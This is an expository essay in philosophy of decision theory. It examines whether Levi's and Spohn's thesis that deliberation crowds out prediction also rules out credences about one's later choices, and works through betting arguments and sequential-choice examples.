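# Predicting one's own later choices under the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

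## Deciding what to do and predicting what one will do

Decision theory studies how someone should choose when she is unsure what will come of her choice. She is usually unsure about things outside her, such as the weather or other people's plans, but she can also be unsure about her own acts. Suppose Ruth is deciding at ten in the evening whether to set an alarm for six, and tomorrow morning she will decide whether to go running. She knows that she usually runs if she sets the alarm and mostly sleeps on if she doesn't. While she is deciding about the alarm, may she also have an opinion on how likely she is to set it? And may she have one on how likely she is to run?

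The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn answered no to the question about the alarm. Their view, known by Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", is that someone choosing among several acts should not assign probabilities to those acts while she is choosing. But Levi, and Spohn in his later work, let her assign probabilities to choices she will face only later, such as whether to run. So while Ruth is deciding whether to set the alarm, she may think she will probably run if she sets it, but not that she will probably set it. This looks odd at first, because both acts are hers and both lie in the future, even if the alarm is only seconds away.

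### Credences, bets and options

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, given as a probability from 0 to 1. If Ruth's credence in rain at six is 0.45, she thinks rain a little less likely than not. Decision theorists often measure credences by bets, as Rabinowicz explains in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). A bet is fair for Ruth if she would as readily buy it as sell it at a given price. Her betting rate is that price divided by the prize, and Rabinowicz sets the credence equal to this rate. In his example, a price of 90 and a prize of 200 give a rate of 0.45. The method idealises by assuming that the highest price at which Ruth would buy the bet is also the lowest at which she would sell it. It also assumes that the ratio stays the same when the prize grows or shrinks, which is plausible enough for small sums. Ruth's bets on rain don't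 affect the weather, but a bet on her own run would give her a reason to run. The betting arguments for Levi's and Spohn's view start from this difference.

An option is an act that the agent takes to be under her control in the choice she is now making. Setting the alarm is an option for Ruth tonight, and so is leaving it off. Whether an act counts as under her control depends on how finely the situation is described. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives the example of going from one place to another. Something may always get in the way, but a model of the decision can leave this out and treat the whole trip as one act under the agent's control. A model that divides the trip into steps cannot treat it this way, because the agent might then have probabilities for arriving given different sequences of steps. Setting the alarm can likewise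 be divided into finding the phone, unlocking it and so on. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that an act is an option only if the agent is fully convinced that she will carry it out if she chooses it.

Running fails that test tonight because nothing Ruth can choose at ten in the evening guarantees that she will run at six. She can only make it more likely. The run is a later choice, one she expects to face after the present one and cannot make now.

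How much likelier the alarm makes it is a matter of conditional credence, the credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. Say that Ruth's credence in running, given that she sets the alarm, is 0.7, and given that she does not, 0.2. In symbols, P(run|alarm) = 0.7 and P(run|no alarm) = 0.2. Say also that a run is worth 10 to her, that staying in bed is worth 0, and that the alarm costs her 1 in lost sleep whatever she then does. The expected utility of an option is the average of what its outcomes are worth to her, weighted by how probable she takes each to be if she chooses that option:

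- set the alarm: 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6
- leave it off: 0.2 × 10 = 2

If Ruth's standard of rational choice is to maximise expected utility, setting the alarm is her only admissible option, meaning the only one her standard permits. Leaving it off is still available, because she can do it, even though it would be a mistake by her own standard. Levi's argument for the crowding-out thesis depends on this distinction between available and admissible options.

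Decision theorists call a problem like Ruth's, with several choices in order, a sequential decision, and they draw it as a tree. At the first choice node, Ruth either sets the alarm or leaves it off. Each branch leads to a second choice node the next morning, where she either runs or stays in bed. The branches end in terminal nodes, which show what each outcome is worth. A chance node for the rain could come before the terminal nodes. A strategy fixes what to do at every choice node, including those Ruth will never reach if she follows it. One of the eight strategies is to set the alarm and then run, but to stay in bed if the alarm is off. At any moment Ruth is at one node, and her only options are the branches leaving it.

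### The weak and the strong thesis

The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" covers a weak and a strong thesis, and most later discussion uses Rabinowicz's wording of them. On the weak thesis, someone who faces a choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero," to any of the "options among which his choice is being made". On the strong thesis, he "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them.

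While Ruth is still choosing, the weak thesis rules out her being certain that she will or won't set the alarm, but it allows her a credence of 0.95 that she will. The strong thesis rules out her having any credence about it, including 0.5. Having no probability for something is easy to confuse with being evenly split about it. Hájek illustrates the difference in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* with a choice between red and white wine at dinner. Under the thesis, which he goes on to reject, someone who is still deliberating may not give each wine a probability of a half, or give red two thirds to reflect a leaning towards it.

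The gap is limited in two ways. First, it lasts only as long as the deliberation. Hájek notes that several proponents see nothing wrong with having credences about the wine before one starts deliberating or after one has decided. Second, Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities. Suppose that Ruth has not yet looked at the forecast. The thesis allows her a credence of 0.3 that she will set the alarm if the forecast is bad, and 0.8 that she will if it is good. But if she also has a credence of 0.5 in a bad forecast, the probability calculus gives her an unconditional credence in setting the alarm of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, which the strong thesis excludes.

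Levi called the weak thesis false as Rabinowicz stated it, though only for reasons that he himself describes as trivial. Ruth is certain that she will either set the alarm or leave it off. This prediction about her own choice has probability 1 and does not interfere with her deliberation. A note to Levi's earlier *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice* (1993) compares deliberation with the toss of a die. Someone about to toss a die takes for granted that it can land on each of six faces and that it will land on exactly one. The deliberating agent likewise takes for granted that she can make each of several propositions true by choosing, and that she will make exactly one of them true.

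This objection to the wording is weak, because Rabinowicz's thesis concerns options and "one or the other" is not one of Ruth's options. Levi's other point is stronger. A proposition can have probability 0 even though the agent has not ruled it out. Suppose that the alarm has a continuous dial and that Ruth might stop it at any point between six and seven, with no point more probable than another. Each exact point then has probability 0, yet she will stop at one of them. Levi holds that what matters for choice is whether an option is a serious possibility, meaning that it is consistent with everything the agent is certain of. His own weak thesis is that someone choosing among a set of options should judge every one of them to be a serious possibility. Rabinowicz's version entails this thesis, but not the reverse. With two options and no dial, the difference disappears, and we can take the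 weak thesis to be that, while choosing, the agent is not certain that she will, or will not, take a given option.

Levi and Rabinowicz nearly agree on the strong thesis. In Levi's formulation, if Ruth is choosing between setting her alarm for six o'clock, setting it for seven o'clock and setting no alarm, she should not assign any credence to "six" or to "six or seven". The only exceptions are certainty that she will take one of the three options and zero credence that she will take none. Levi also writes that the agent should not have the other credences, where Rabinowicz writes that she does not. Levi grants that an agent could have them without contradicting herself, but claims that they have no place in her deliberation.

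The word "prediction" is also used in more than one sense. Hájek remarks that it normally means a forecast of some particular event. In a lottery with a million tickets, he gives each ticket a one-in-a-million credence of winning but predicts nothing about the winner. Because the strong thesis concerns credences of any size, he renames it "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". Levi uses "prediction" both for being certain that something will happen and for judging how probable it is. Roughly, the weak thesis is about certainty and the strong thesis is about judgments of probability.

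### From Kant to Levi's slogan

The idea that deciding and predicting interfere with each other is older than decision theory, and people usually trace it to Kant. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines knowing a man's character and circumstances well enough to predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse, and maintains that the man would still be free. One can view an act as an event in nature, with causes, or from the standpoint of freedom. Rabinowicz, who retells this, admits that Kant was mainly concerned with causal explanation and did not quite claim that acts seen from the standpoint of freedom are unpredictable, though it is tempting to read him that way. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, sets Levi's slogan beside Kant's remark that practical reasoning must proceed "under the idea of freedom".

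Kant's contrast applies to what one is doing now, to what one does at other times, and to what other people do. Ruth can look at her setting the alarm, tomorrow's run, or her neighbour's run in either way, so the contrast does not single out the alarm.

A narrower view, still Kantian in spirit, reserves the standpoint of freedom primarily for the acts one is currently deliberating about, and contrasts the deliberator with an observer. An observer can predict what Ruth will do about the alarm, but Ruth cannot while she is deliberating about it. Christine Korsgaard has suggested that even Kant's own standpoint of freedom is rooted in deliberation, so that the freedom one may believe in is in the first place one's own. The crowding-out thesis grew out of the narrower view. Anyone who comes to the thesis from Kant's wider view will expect it to cover the run as well.

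In the twentieth century the weak thesis came before the strong one. Rabinowicz's list of its defenders begins with the economist G. L. S. Shackle, in *Time in Economics* (1958), followed by Carl Ginet's "Can the Will Be Caused?" (1962) and David Pears's "Predicting and Deciding" (1968). Richard Jeffrey and Frederic Schick joined them in the 1970s. Some of these defenders held that a deliberating agent cannot be certain what she will choose, others that she cannot believe it or cannot know it. Jeffrey had earlier developed a theory, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), that treats acts as propositions like any others. Rabinowicz observes that the theory in its original form implied that the agent has unconditional probabilities for her options, which the strong thesis rules out.

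Spohn introduced the strong thesis in 1977, in a paper that compares four mathematical models of decision. He stated it as a condition on such models, requiring that no adequate quantitative model of decision "explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". He exempted trivial cases, such as the probability of an act given that same act, which is 1. He thought the principle too obvious to need much defense, and he used it to reject Jeffrey's model.

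Levi came to the strong thesis later, and he credits Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to it. *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice*, usually dated to 1989, is part of his larger argument about what principles of rationality are for. Levi argues there that if an agent uses these principles to criticise her own conduct, they cannot also serve as laws for predicting conduct or as blueprints for rational automata. The slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction appears in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), which reprints the paper and also includes a variant, that being an agent crowds out being a predictor.

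### One phrase for two choices

Neither the slogan nor its variant specifies a time, which makes it easy to confuse setting the alarm with running. "Predicting one's own action" applies both when Ruth wonders tonight whether she will set the alarm and when she wonders tonight whether she will run.

In *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, Ledwig reports that Spohn applies his principle to the agent's future acts, those open to her in the decision, and not to her past acts or other people's. In a second paper, reprinted in van der Hoek's *Uncertainty, Rationality, and Agency* (2006), Ledwig points out that "future actions" is ambiguous. It may refer to acts that one can perform now and that extend at least minimally into the future, or to acts that one cannot perform now but will be able to perform later. Setting the alarm is a future action in the first sense,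 and running is one in the second. Ledwig adds that Spohn does not distinguish the two senses, though she takes his principle to concern acts that one can perform now.

His own illustrations show how easily one moves from present choices to later ones. In one of them, as Ledwig retells it, a friend asks him whether he will come to a party tonight. If he says yes, he is accepting an invitation, or even promising, and nobody would take the answer for a forecast. That seems right, but the party is presumably some hours off, so he is now choosing only how to answer, and going is a later choice.

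The same act can also be a matter for prediction at one time and for decision at another. Spohn allows that someone might call it very unlikely that he will wear shorts outdoors next winter. Once winter has come and he has to decide whether to wear them, the remark is "out of place". Similarly, at ten in the evening Ruth can only expect or doubt that she will run. At six, with her shoes on, running is an option, and the alarm has become a fact about the night before. Levi says more generally that whether a proposition describes an act or part of the agent's circumstances depends on which decision one is considering.

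The way people ordinarily talk about deliberation adds to the difficulty. Howard Sobel, in a comment that Rabinowicz prints, observes that people mostly deliberate about what to do tomorrow, or at least later than this exact moment. Ruth may well lie there asking "Shall I run tomorrow?" and feel that she is deciding about the run, though all she can settle before she falls asleep is the alarm.

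## Whether the arguments about present options also cover later ones

Ruth cannot evaluate setting the alarm tonight without some opinion on how likely she is to run tomorrow. If the arguments for the strong thesis also ruled out that opinion, she could not plan at all. We can check whether they do by replacing tonight's choice about the alarm with tomorrow's choice about the run in each argument and seeing whether the argument still works.

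### Spohn's argument that the credences have no role

According to Spohn (1977), a decision maker ranks her options by how much she would like what results from each, and takes the one she likes most. Her credences in the options, meaning how likely she thinks she is to take each one, play no part in the ranking. Nor could anyone infer them from her choices or preferences, and decision models are meant to capture beliefs and desires that can be inferred this way. Spohn concludes that it makes no sense to attribute credences in options to a decision maker, and that models should leave them out.

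Ruth's calculation fits this description. Setting the alarm is worth 6 to her and leaving it off is worth 2, whether she began the evening 5% or 95% confident that she would set it.

Ruth's credence that she will run, by contrast, affects whether she should set the alarm. Setting it is worth 6 only because she thinks she is 70% likely to run if she sets it. If she thought this only 20% likely, setting the alarm would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and she should leave it off. Setting it is better only if this credence is above 0.3. Someone who knew what Ruth cares about and saw her set the alarm could therefore infer something about how she expects to choose in the morning. So Spohn's argument applies only to the present choice, without any added restriction.

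The inference from "these credences play no role in deliberation" to "they do not exist" is less secure. Hájek borrows a parallel from Edward Elliott: in Leonard Savage's decision theory, an agent's feelings about events outside her control make no difference to what she should do, but she can still have them. Ruth would still rather it stayed dry tomorrow. Hájek also thinks that people plainly do judge how likely they are to take their options. Someone choosing between jobs at two universities may become more confident that she will go to one of them when its dean adds $10,000 to the salary, while she is still deliberating. These examples count against the claim that a deliberating agent has no such credences. They don't count against Spohn's conclusion about models, or against Levi, who objects only that such credences are a "useless epiphenomenon".

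Rabinowicz asks what harm it does to have credences about one's present options. Suppose that at nine o'clock, before she began to think about the alarm, Ruth was 80% confident that she would set it, because she usually does. At ten, while she is deliberating, she has the same evidence. If the credence does not interfere with her decision, its uselessness is no reason to give it up. He also suggests that such credences can save time in deliberation. Ruth could set the alarm for four o'clock, but that looks unattractive and she thinks she is very unlikely to do it, so she need not spend time considering it.

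His last example is Death in Damascus, which comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). A man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will be in and is waiting there. Suppose the man thinks the prediction is 90% likely to be right, whichever city he chooses. If he is 75% confident that he will flee, he should be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% confident that Death is in Aleppo, which gives him a reason to stay. As he leans towards staying, his confidence that he will flee drops, say to 25%. He should then be 70% confident that Death is in Damascus, which gives him a reason to flee. His credences in his options explain why he cannot settle on either.

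In a comment that Rabinowicz prints, Spohn answers that the examples of the neglected option and of Death treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate. He thinks the theory is entirely inadequate for that purpose and that no adequate one exists. This reply handles the four o'clock alarm well enough. Ruth decides how long to think about an option before she decides whether to take it, so taking it is still a later choice while she decides how long to think.

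Death in Damascus is harder to set aside. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what it would bring about, given how the world already is. As Hájek points out, it therefore needs credences about how the world is, and the man in Damascus needs a credence about where Death is. If he has one, and knows how well Death predicts, he can work out his credence in fleeing. So if the thesis rules out a credence in fleeing, it also rules out one about where Death is, and he can't calculate what his options are worth. Spohn's answer concerns how the man's thinking unfolds, so it doesn't address this difficulty with how he evaluates his options.

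Levi accepts a similar consequence for Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has predicted her choice. He holds that if deliberation crowds out prediction, the problem is not a proper decision problem, and he counts that against causal decision theory. Spohn's argument is therefore most convincing to someone who already evaluates options only by how probable their results are given each option.

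### Spohn's betting argument

Spohn also argues that betting could not reveal credences in one's own options. If Ruth has a credence in a proposition, she should buy a small bet on it whenever the ratio of price to prize is below that credence. But when the bet is on one of her own options, she considers only her net gain, the prize minus the price. If the gain is large enough to make that option her best one, she buys the bet and takes the option. Otherwise, she declines the bet. Since the ratio does not matter to her, she has no betting rate for the option, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence in it either.

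Rabinowicz illustrates this with two options that differ in utility by 4. Ruth's options differ by the same amount, since setting the alarm is worth 6 to her and leaving it off is worth 2. Suppose someone offers her bets that she will leave the alarm off, with money counted in the same units as utility. One bet costs 10 and pays 15. If she buys it and leaves the alarm off, she gets 2 + 5 = 7, which is better than the 6 she would get by setting the alarm. Another bet costs 4 and pays 6. Buying it and leaving the alarm off would give her only 2 + 2 = 4, so she should decline it and set the alarm. Both bets have a price-to-prize ratio of two thirds, so she would treat them alike if her decision depended on a betting rate.

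Buying the first bet is attractive only if Ruth will then leave the alarm off. Rabinowicz objects that Spohn must be assuming she is certain that she will. She may know that she can leave it off if she decides to, but buying the bet is not the same as deciding to, and if she might still set the alarm, she risks losing 10. She could rule out setting it if she were certain that she would choose rationally. But then, once she had worked out which option is best, she would also be certain which one she will take. The weak thesis excludes that certainty, and Spohn surely does not mean to defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

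Hájek notices that the argument does not depend on deliberation, so it should apply equally to later acts. Suppose that tomorrow Ruth will choose between tea, worth 2 to her, and coffee, worth 6, and that she is certain tonight that she will choose whichever is then worth more. Someone offers her the same two bets, this time on tea. If she pays 10 for a prize of 15, tea will be worth 17 to her tomorrow and coffee 6, so she will choose tea and end up with 7 after subtracting the price. That is better than the 6 she would get from coffee without a bet. If she pays 4 for a prize of 6, she will again choose tea, but she will end up with only 4. So she should buy the first bet and decline the second, as with the alarm. The argument requires an agent who is certain of her own rationality, but it works the same way whether she will act now or tomorrow.

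Hájek mainly objects to the premise that credences are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because he would lie awake worrying about it. The problem is that the bet affects whether he falls asleep, and it arises even though falling asleep isn't a choice. We wouldn't conclude from this that he has no credence about falling asleep when nobody has offered him a bet.

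### Levi's argument that rules of choice would be empty

Levi's argument also uses bets, but it depends on the idea that rules of rational choice are for identifying mistakes among the things Ruth could do. Some of her available options must therefore be inadmissible at least sometimes. Levi argues that none ever would be if she had credences in her options and used them to decide which bets to accept.

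Suppose that Ruth does have such credences, and that someone offers her a bet which pays 10 if she sets the alarm. Call the price C. She can combine either of her options with buying or declining the bet:

- buy the bet and set the alarm: 6 + 10 − C = 16 − C
- decline the bet and set the alarm: 6
- buy the bet and leave the alarm off: 2 − C
- decline the bet and leave the alarm off: 2

At any price below 10, she does best to buy the bet and set the alarm. At exactly 10, doing both is worth 6, the same as setting the alarm without the bet and more than leaving the alarm off, with or without the bet. Above 10 she would rather decline the bet, so the most she would pay is the whole prize, and her betting rate is 10/10 = 1. If that rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will set the alarm, and by the weak thesis leaving it off is not one of her options. The same reasoning removes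 every inadmissible option, so Ruth's rule of choice never rules out anything she could do. Levi keeps the rule and the weak thesis but gives up the credences.

This calculation covers only buying bets. If Ruth could instead sell the same bet, she would receive C, and she would owe 10 if she set the alarm. She could sell it for 5, leave the alarm off, and end up with 2 + 5 = 7. She would sell at any price above 4. At a price of 7 she would therefore be glad either to buy or to sell the bet, so no single betting rate describes her. Levi himself says it is not clear that there is always a betting rate in this situation. The example gives more support to Spohn's conclusion that Ruth has no betting rate than to a rate of 1.

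Rabinowicz objects to a different step. Levi has shown that Ruth would buy the bet together with setting the alarm, but her betting rate should depend on whether she would buy the bet on its own. If there is any chance that she will leave the alarm off, a bet that costs 10 and pays at most 10 could lose her money but could not make her any. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, and is willing to swerve, but should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve.

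Levi replies that this doubt cannot arise. Ruth has the option of buying the bet and setting the alarm, so she must be sure that she will do both if she chooses to. She could consider the bet on its own only if setting the alarm were not up to her. In that case Levi allows her a credence about the alarm, because she is not deliberating about it.

Levi is right that Ruth controls the combination, but this guarantees only that she will set the alarm if she chooses the combination. Her credence in setting the alarm must also take account of whether she will choose it. Levi partly concedes this when he says that a betting rate found in this way does not reveal how probable she thinks it is that she will set the alarm. His argument shows that if her credences in her options determined what bets on them were worth, her credence in choosing an admissible option would have to be 1. It does not apply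 to someone whose credences don't determine what such bets are worth. Levi's only remaining objection to such credences is Spohn's, that they are useless.

Tied options raise a further problem. If setting the alarm for six and for half past six were equally good, Rabinowicz thinks that Levi's reasoning would give each a rate of 1, which is incoherent. Levi answers that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets. Only the bet that she will choose one or the other has a rate of 1, and her liking them equally does not settle the rate for either. This seems a fair answer, though it means that the method yields no rate for a tied option.

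Hájek's objections don't depend on how we interpret the bets. A rational agent need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence may leave room for doubt. Even if Ruth is certain that she will choose the best option, she may be deliberating because she doesn't yet know which one it is, and both options are serious possibilities for her until she has done the sum. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once, but Hájek says that such an agent has no need to deliberate. He also points out that being certain one won't do something is different from being unable to do it, since he can still drink the white wine after deciding on the red.

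Whether or not these objections succeed, Levi's argument works only for present choices. Ruth has four combinations to choose from only because she can decide on the bet and the alarm together. Tonight she can buy a bet on tomorrow's run, but she can't yet choose to run, so what she would pay for the bet depends on how likely she thinks she is to run. The point about empty rules doesn't apply to later choices either. If Ruth were certain that she would run whether or not she set the alarm, she would still need her rule of choice to decide about the alarm. Setting it would be worth 10 − 1 = 9 and leaving it off would be worth 10, so by that rule she should leave it off.

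### The forgotten bet

Rabinowicz also repaired Spohn's betting argument so that it no longer requires Ruth to be certain of her own rationality. Suppose she has a low credence in leaving the alarm off, and someone then offers her the bet that costs 10 and pays 15. She thinks that if she bought the bet, she would probably leave the alarm off, because doing so would then be worth 7 to her. She therefore thinks she will probably buy it. The offer alone raised her credence in leaving the alarm off. But a betting rate is a disposition to accept bets if someone offers them, and the offer should not change it. So if credences are betting rates, Ruth has no credence in leaving the alarm off.

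But this version also covers later choices. Suppose that Ruth has already set the alarm and has nothing else to decide tonight. She is 70% confident that she will run, so the morning is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to her. Now someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she runs, and she thinks the prize would make her 90% likely to run. With the bet, the morning is worth 0.9 × (10 + 10) = 18 before she pays for it. She would therefore pay up to 11 for a prize of 10, because the bet also makes her more likely to run. The ratio of price to prize is 1.1, which cannot be her credence because credences cannot exceed 1.

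Rabinowicz makes the same point with the probability calculus. Once someone offers Ruth the bet, buying it is one of her present options. If she is 90% likely to run if she buys the bet and 70% likely to run if she doesn't, then a credence of 0.8 in running commits her to a credence of (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5 in buying it. The strong thesis rules out the credence in buying, so it also rules out the credence in running. Usually nobody has offered her such a bet, but the argument defines her credences by the bets she would accept if someone did.

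Some philosophers accept a wider ban that also covers later choices. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn seems to have considered it in a 1978 book, and Frederic Schick extends the weak thesis to later choices because one can agonise over them beforehand. Spohn dropped the wider ban in *Strategic Rationality* (1999). Rabinowicz thinks that an argument that ruled out ever predicting one's future acts would be deeply worrying, and he looks for a way to limit it.

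He considers a case in which Ruth will forget the bet as soon as she accepts it. She knows this when she decides whether to accept, and she will hear of the bet again only when the morning is over. The bet can't help get her out of bed, so she is still 70% likely to run. The bet raises the value of the morning from 7 to 0.7 × 20 = 14, so she will pay up to 7 for it. Her betting rate is now 0.7, the same as her credence.

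Such bets are fictions, but measuring credences by bets always involves some fiction. For example, if a stranger offers Ruth a bet on rain, she may suspect that he has seen a better forecast, but decision theorists tell her to ignore that suspicion. A defender of the thesis can therefore say that the forgotten bet need only be possible. It is impossible for a present option, because if Ruth chooses the bet and the alarm at the same moment, there is "no time to forget" the bet before she decides about the alarm. The repaired argument therefore applies to the alarm but not to the run.

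This limit depends on the two choices being simultaneous, but deliberation takes time. If Ruth spends ten minutes deciding about the alarm, she could buy a bet in the fifth minute, forget it, and decide in the tenth. The bet would measure her credence in setting the alarm while she was still deliberating. If a defender answered that in the fifth minute her decision is still a later choice, the thesis would cover only the moment she makes up her mind, which is much less than Spohn and Levi claim.

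Rabinowicz accepts that Ruth has no betting rate for an option if she must choose the bet and the option together. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates, and describes another way to connect the two. Suppose Ruth is 80% confident that she will set the alarm. She promises to buy or sell a bet that pays 10 if she sets it, whichever the other party demands, and she has no idea which that will be. The promise gives her no reason to set the alarm or leave it off, because she may end up on either side of the bet. At a price of 8, buying and selling are both worth 0 to her on average. At a price of 7, buying is worth 1 and selling is worth −1. If she judges the promise by the worse of the two, she will accept it only at a price of 8, so the ratio of price to prize again equals her credence of 80%.

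Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what others will ask of them, and that Ruth would refuse if she followed Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty. But the arrangement works for both the alarm and the run, without requiring anyone to forget anything. Anyone who accepts it can't cite the difficulty of betting on one's own acts as a difference between present and later choices.

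### Whether predicting an act treats it as out of one's hands

People are often drawn to the thesis by a thought about control over one's choices rather than about bets. When Ruth deliberates about setting the alarm, she takes the choice to be up to her, but when she predicts whether she will set it, she seems to regard herself as an object that outside forces push around. Hájek finds a version of this argument in a 2009 paper by Jennie Louise, who doesn't explicitly endorse it. He replies that it would apply equally to other people's predictions about what Ruth will do and to her own prediction about tomorrow's run. Her neighbour may expect her to set the alarm because he knows she makes sensible decisions. If he can predict what she will do without denying that it is up to her, Hájek sees no reason why she can't.

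He also imagines someone who knows a great deal about an agent's decision and has formed credences about what that agent will do. She then discovers that she is the agent. It would be odd if she had to give up her credences, since the discovery only adds to her evidence about the decision.

Huw Price has argued that the agent has nothing to base the credences on, because from her own perspective there is no evidence of how she will choose. Hájek answers that Ruth has the same evidence as her neighbour, such as what she did on other evenings, and her own inclinations as well. Here he follows James Joyce, who rejected the thesis in a 2002 reply to Levi. Joyce agrees that beliefs about what one is about to do play no part in justifying the choice, but he thinks they are needed to explain how deliberation leads to action. In his view, Ruth can't see herself as free to set the alarm unless she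 believes that deciding to set it will cause her to set it, and she can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding, which tend to be self-fulfilling.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, applies this to what he calls an agent's "immediately available acts". Her beliefs about these acts are so closely tied to the causes of the acts that she can create evidence that outweighs whatever she knew before. If Ruth's record suggests that she will set the alarm, but she makes up her mind to leave it off, the record no longer matters. She cannot create such evidence about the run. Believing tonight that she will run may encourage her in the morning, but she will still have to decide when she wakes up, and her record is a good guide to what she will decide. So although Joyce rejects the thesis, he also gives present options a special status. He thinks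 an agent's beliefs about them are unusual, while Levi thinks such beliefs have no place in her deliberation. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that this disagreement is largely about which states to call beliefs.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies to Hájek that choosing a wine is too easy a case to show why anyone would want the thesis. Following Berislav Marušić, she considers a woman who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The woman would go against her evidence if she believed that she will keep up the training, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova compares her with a runner who is sure to train but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds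 on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her training as a matter of luck, as the second treats the lottery, because it is up to her whether she trains. Thinking of it that way might also make her fail.

Vavova still allows the runner a credence about whether she will succeed. Someone who wants to stop smoking, for example, should know how often people fail, so that she can arrange support and avoid trying during a stressful time. Vavova therefore replaces the slogan with the milder claim that deliberation "complicates" prediction, and suggests two ways to develop it. The runner's credence in success could be higher than the known chance, which breaks the usual principle that the two should match. Or she could accept the 30% estimate but be less sure of it than she would be in the lottery case. Both suggestions need more detail before we can tell what credence the runner should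 have.

Hájek's point about other people and later selves does not trouble Vavova. She thinks the bookmaker does disregard the runner's agency, but that this is harmless because he isn't deciding what to do. If the runner is deliberating about what her future self will do, she makes the same mistake in merely predicting it as she would about a present act. There may be nothing wrong with predicting it if she only wants a forecast. So Vavova's argument also applies to later choices, and it covers almost none of the same cases as Levi's. By his test, the marathon isn't one of the runner's options today, since nothing she can decide today guarantees months of training, and he would let her predict her training as she would anyone else's. The wine is an option by his test, but Vavova says such easy choices don't raise her problem.

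Spohn's argument that the credences have no role and Levi's argument about empty rules both support Ledwig's view that Spohn's principle covers only acts one can perform now. Both arguments depend on the fact that Ruth can settle the alarm, but not the run, by comparing her options tonight. The betting arguments apply to both acts in the same way unless we bring in the forgotten bet. The appeal to agency covers whatever is up to Ruth, which on Vavova's view can include the run.

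## What may be predicted about later choices, and in what form

Levi allows an agent to predict her later choices in *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991), which he reprinted in *The Covenant of Reason*. The paper discusses an agent who takes A or B at stage 1. If she takes A, she is sure to face a choice between options 1 and 2 at stage 2, and if she takes B, she is sure to face a choice between options 3 and 4. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says that at stage 1 she "might very well assign credal probabilities" to what she will choose at stage 2 given each of A and B. He adds that she does not yet regard the stage 2 options as available to her.

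In Ruth's case, A is setting the alarm and B is leaving it off, and either way she will choose at six between running and staying in bed. Levi therefore allows her exactly the two probabilities she used to evaluate the alarm, 0.7 and 0.2. He holds that she can predict her choices at other times in the same way as she predicts other people's. She can use her own record of running to predict whether she will run tomorrow, just as she would use her neighbour's record to predict whether he will. She may also assign probabilities to her past choices. If she can't remember whether she set the alarm last Tuesday, she may judge how likely it is that she did.

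### Spohn's route to the same permission

Rabinowicz finds a wider ban in Spohn's *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (1978) that is absent from *Strategic Rationality*, and he takes this for a change of mind. Spohn describes no reversal. He writes in the later work that he "granted from the beginning" that people can have beliefs about their future behaviour, provided they are not deliberating about it now, and that he only wanted to exclude acts "which figure in one's decision situation as things to decide upon". The two accounts are compatible, because the models he used put later acts among the things to decide upon. In these models, which he took from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, an agent chooses a whole series of acts at once. She has credences about what would happen if she followed each possible series, but none about the acts themselves. If Ruth's run matters to her choice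 about the alarm, it belongs in the model and so has no probability. She could predict only those later acts that the model left out.

Such a model gives Ruth bad advice. She has four courses of action:

- set the alarm and run: 10 − 1 = 9
- set the alarm and stay in bed: 0 − 1 = −1
- leave it off and run: 10
- leave it off and stay in bed: 0

Her best plan is to leave the alarm off and run in the morning. But she estimates that if she leaves it off, she will stay in bed four times out of five. Spohn calls this kind of decision situation naive. Tonight she only has to decide whether to set the alarm, and by six o'clock her beliefs and desires may have changed.

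*Strategic Rationality* therefore gives later acts probabilities, but indirectly. A decision situation, in Spohn's sense, consists of the agent's beliefs and desires at the time of a choice, and anything else that determines what is rational for her. Ruth considers which decision situations she might wake up in and works out what would be best in each. Suppose she thinks that if she sets the alarm, there is a 70% chance she will wake up fresh and want a run more than anything else, and a 30% chance she will wake up exhausted and care more about sleep. Since she expects to do whatever is best given her beliefs and desires at the time, her credence in running if she sets the alarm is 0.7.

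This gives her no credence in setting the alarm. Once she has worked out that setting it is best, she could add that she will set it with probability 1, but Spohn regards this as an "epiphenomenal consequence" of her deliberation. He calls the result a partial reconciliation with Jeffrey, who thought that we can predict our own behaviour as well or as badly as any other future event. Spohn notes that most of the formal definitions were already in the 1978 book. In 1999 he adds the conclusion about probabilities.

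Spohn also connects the point with freedom of the will. An agent who has beliefs about what her acts would bring about, but none about whether she will perform them, sees the acts as causes and not as effects. Spohn thinks this makes them free in the basic sense of the word. When he lets her predict later acts, he keeps this freedom for "at least the next action". So tonight Ruth sees setting the alarm as uncaused and the run as partly an effect of it. At six she will see the run as uncaused. Spohn's standpoint of freedom moves with her from one choice to the next, unlike Kant's, which applied to all her acts at once.

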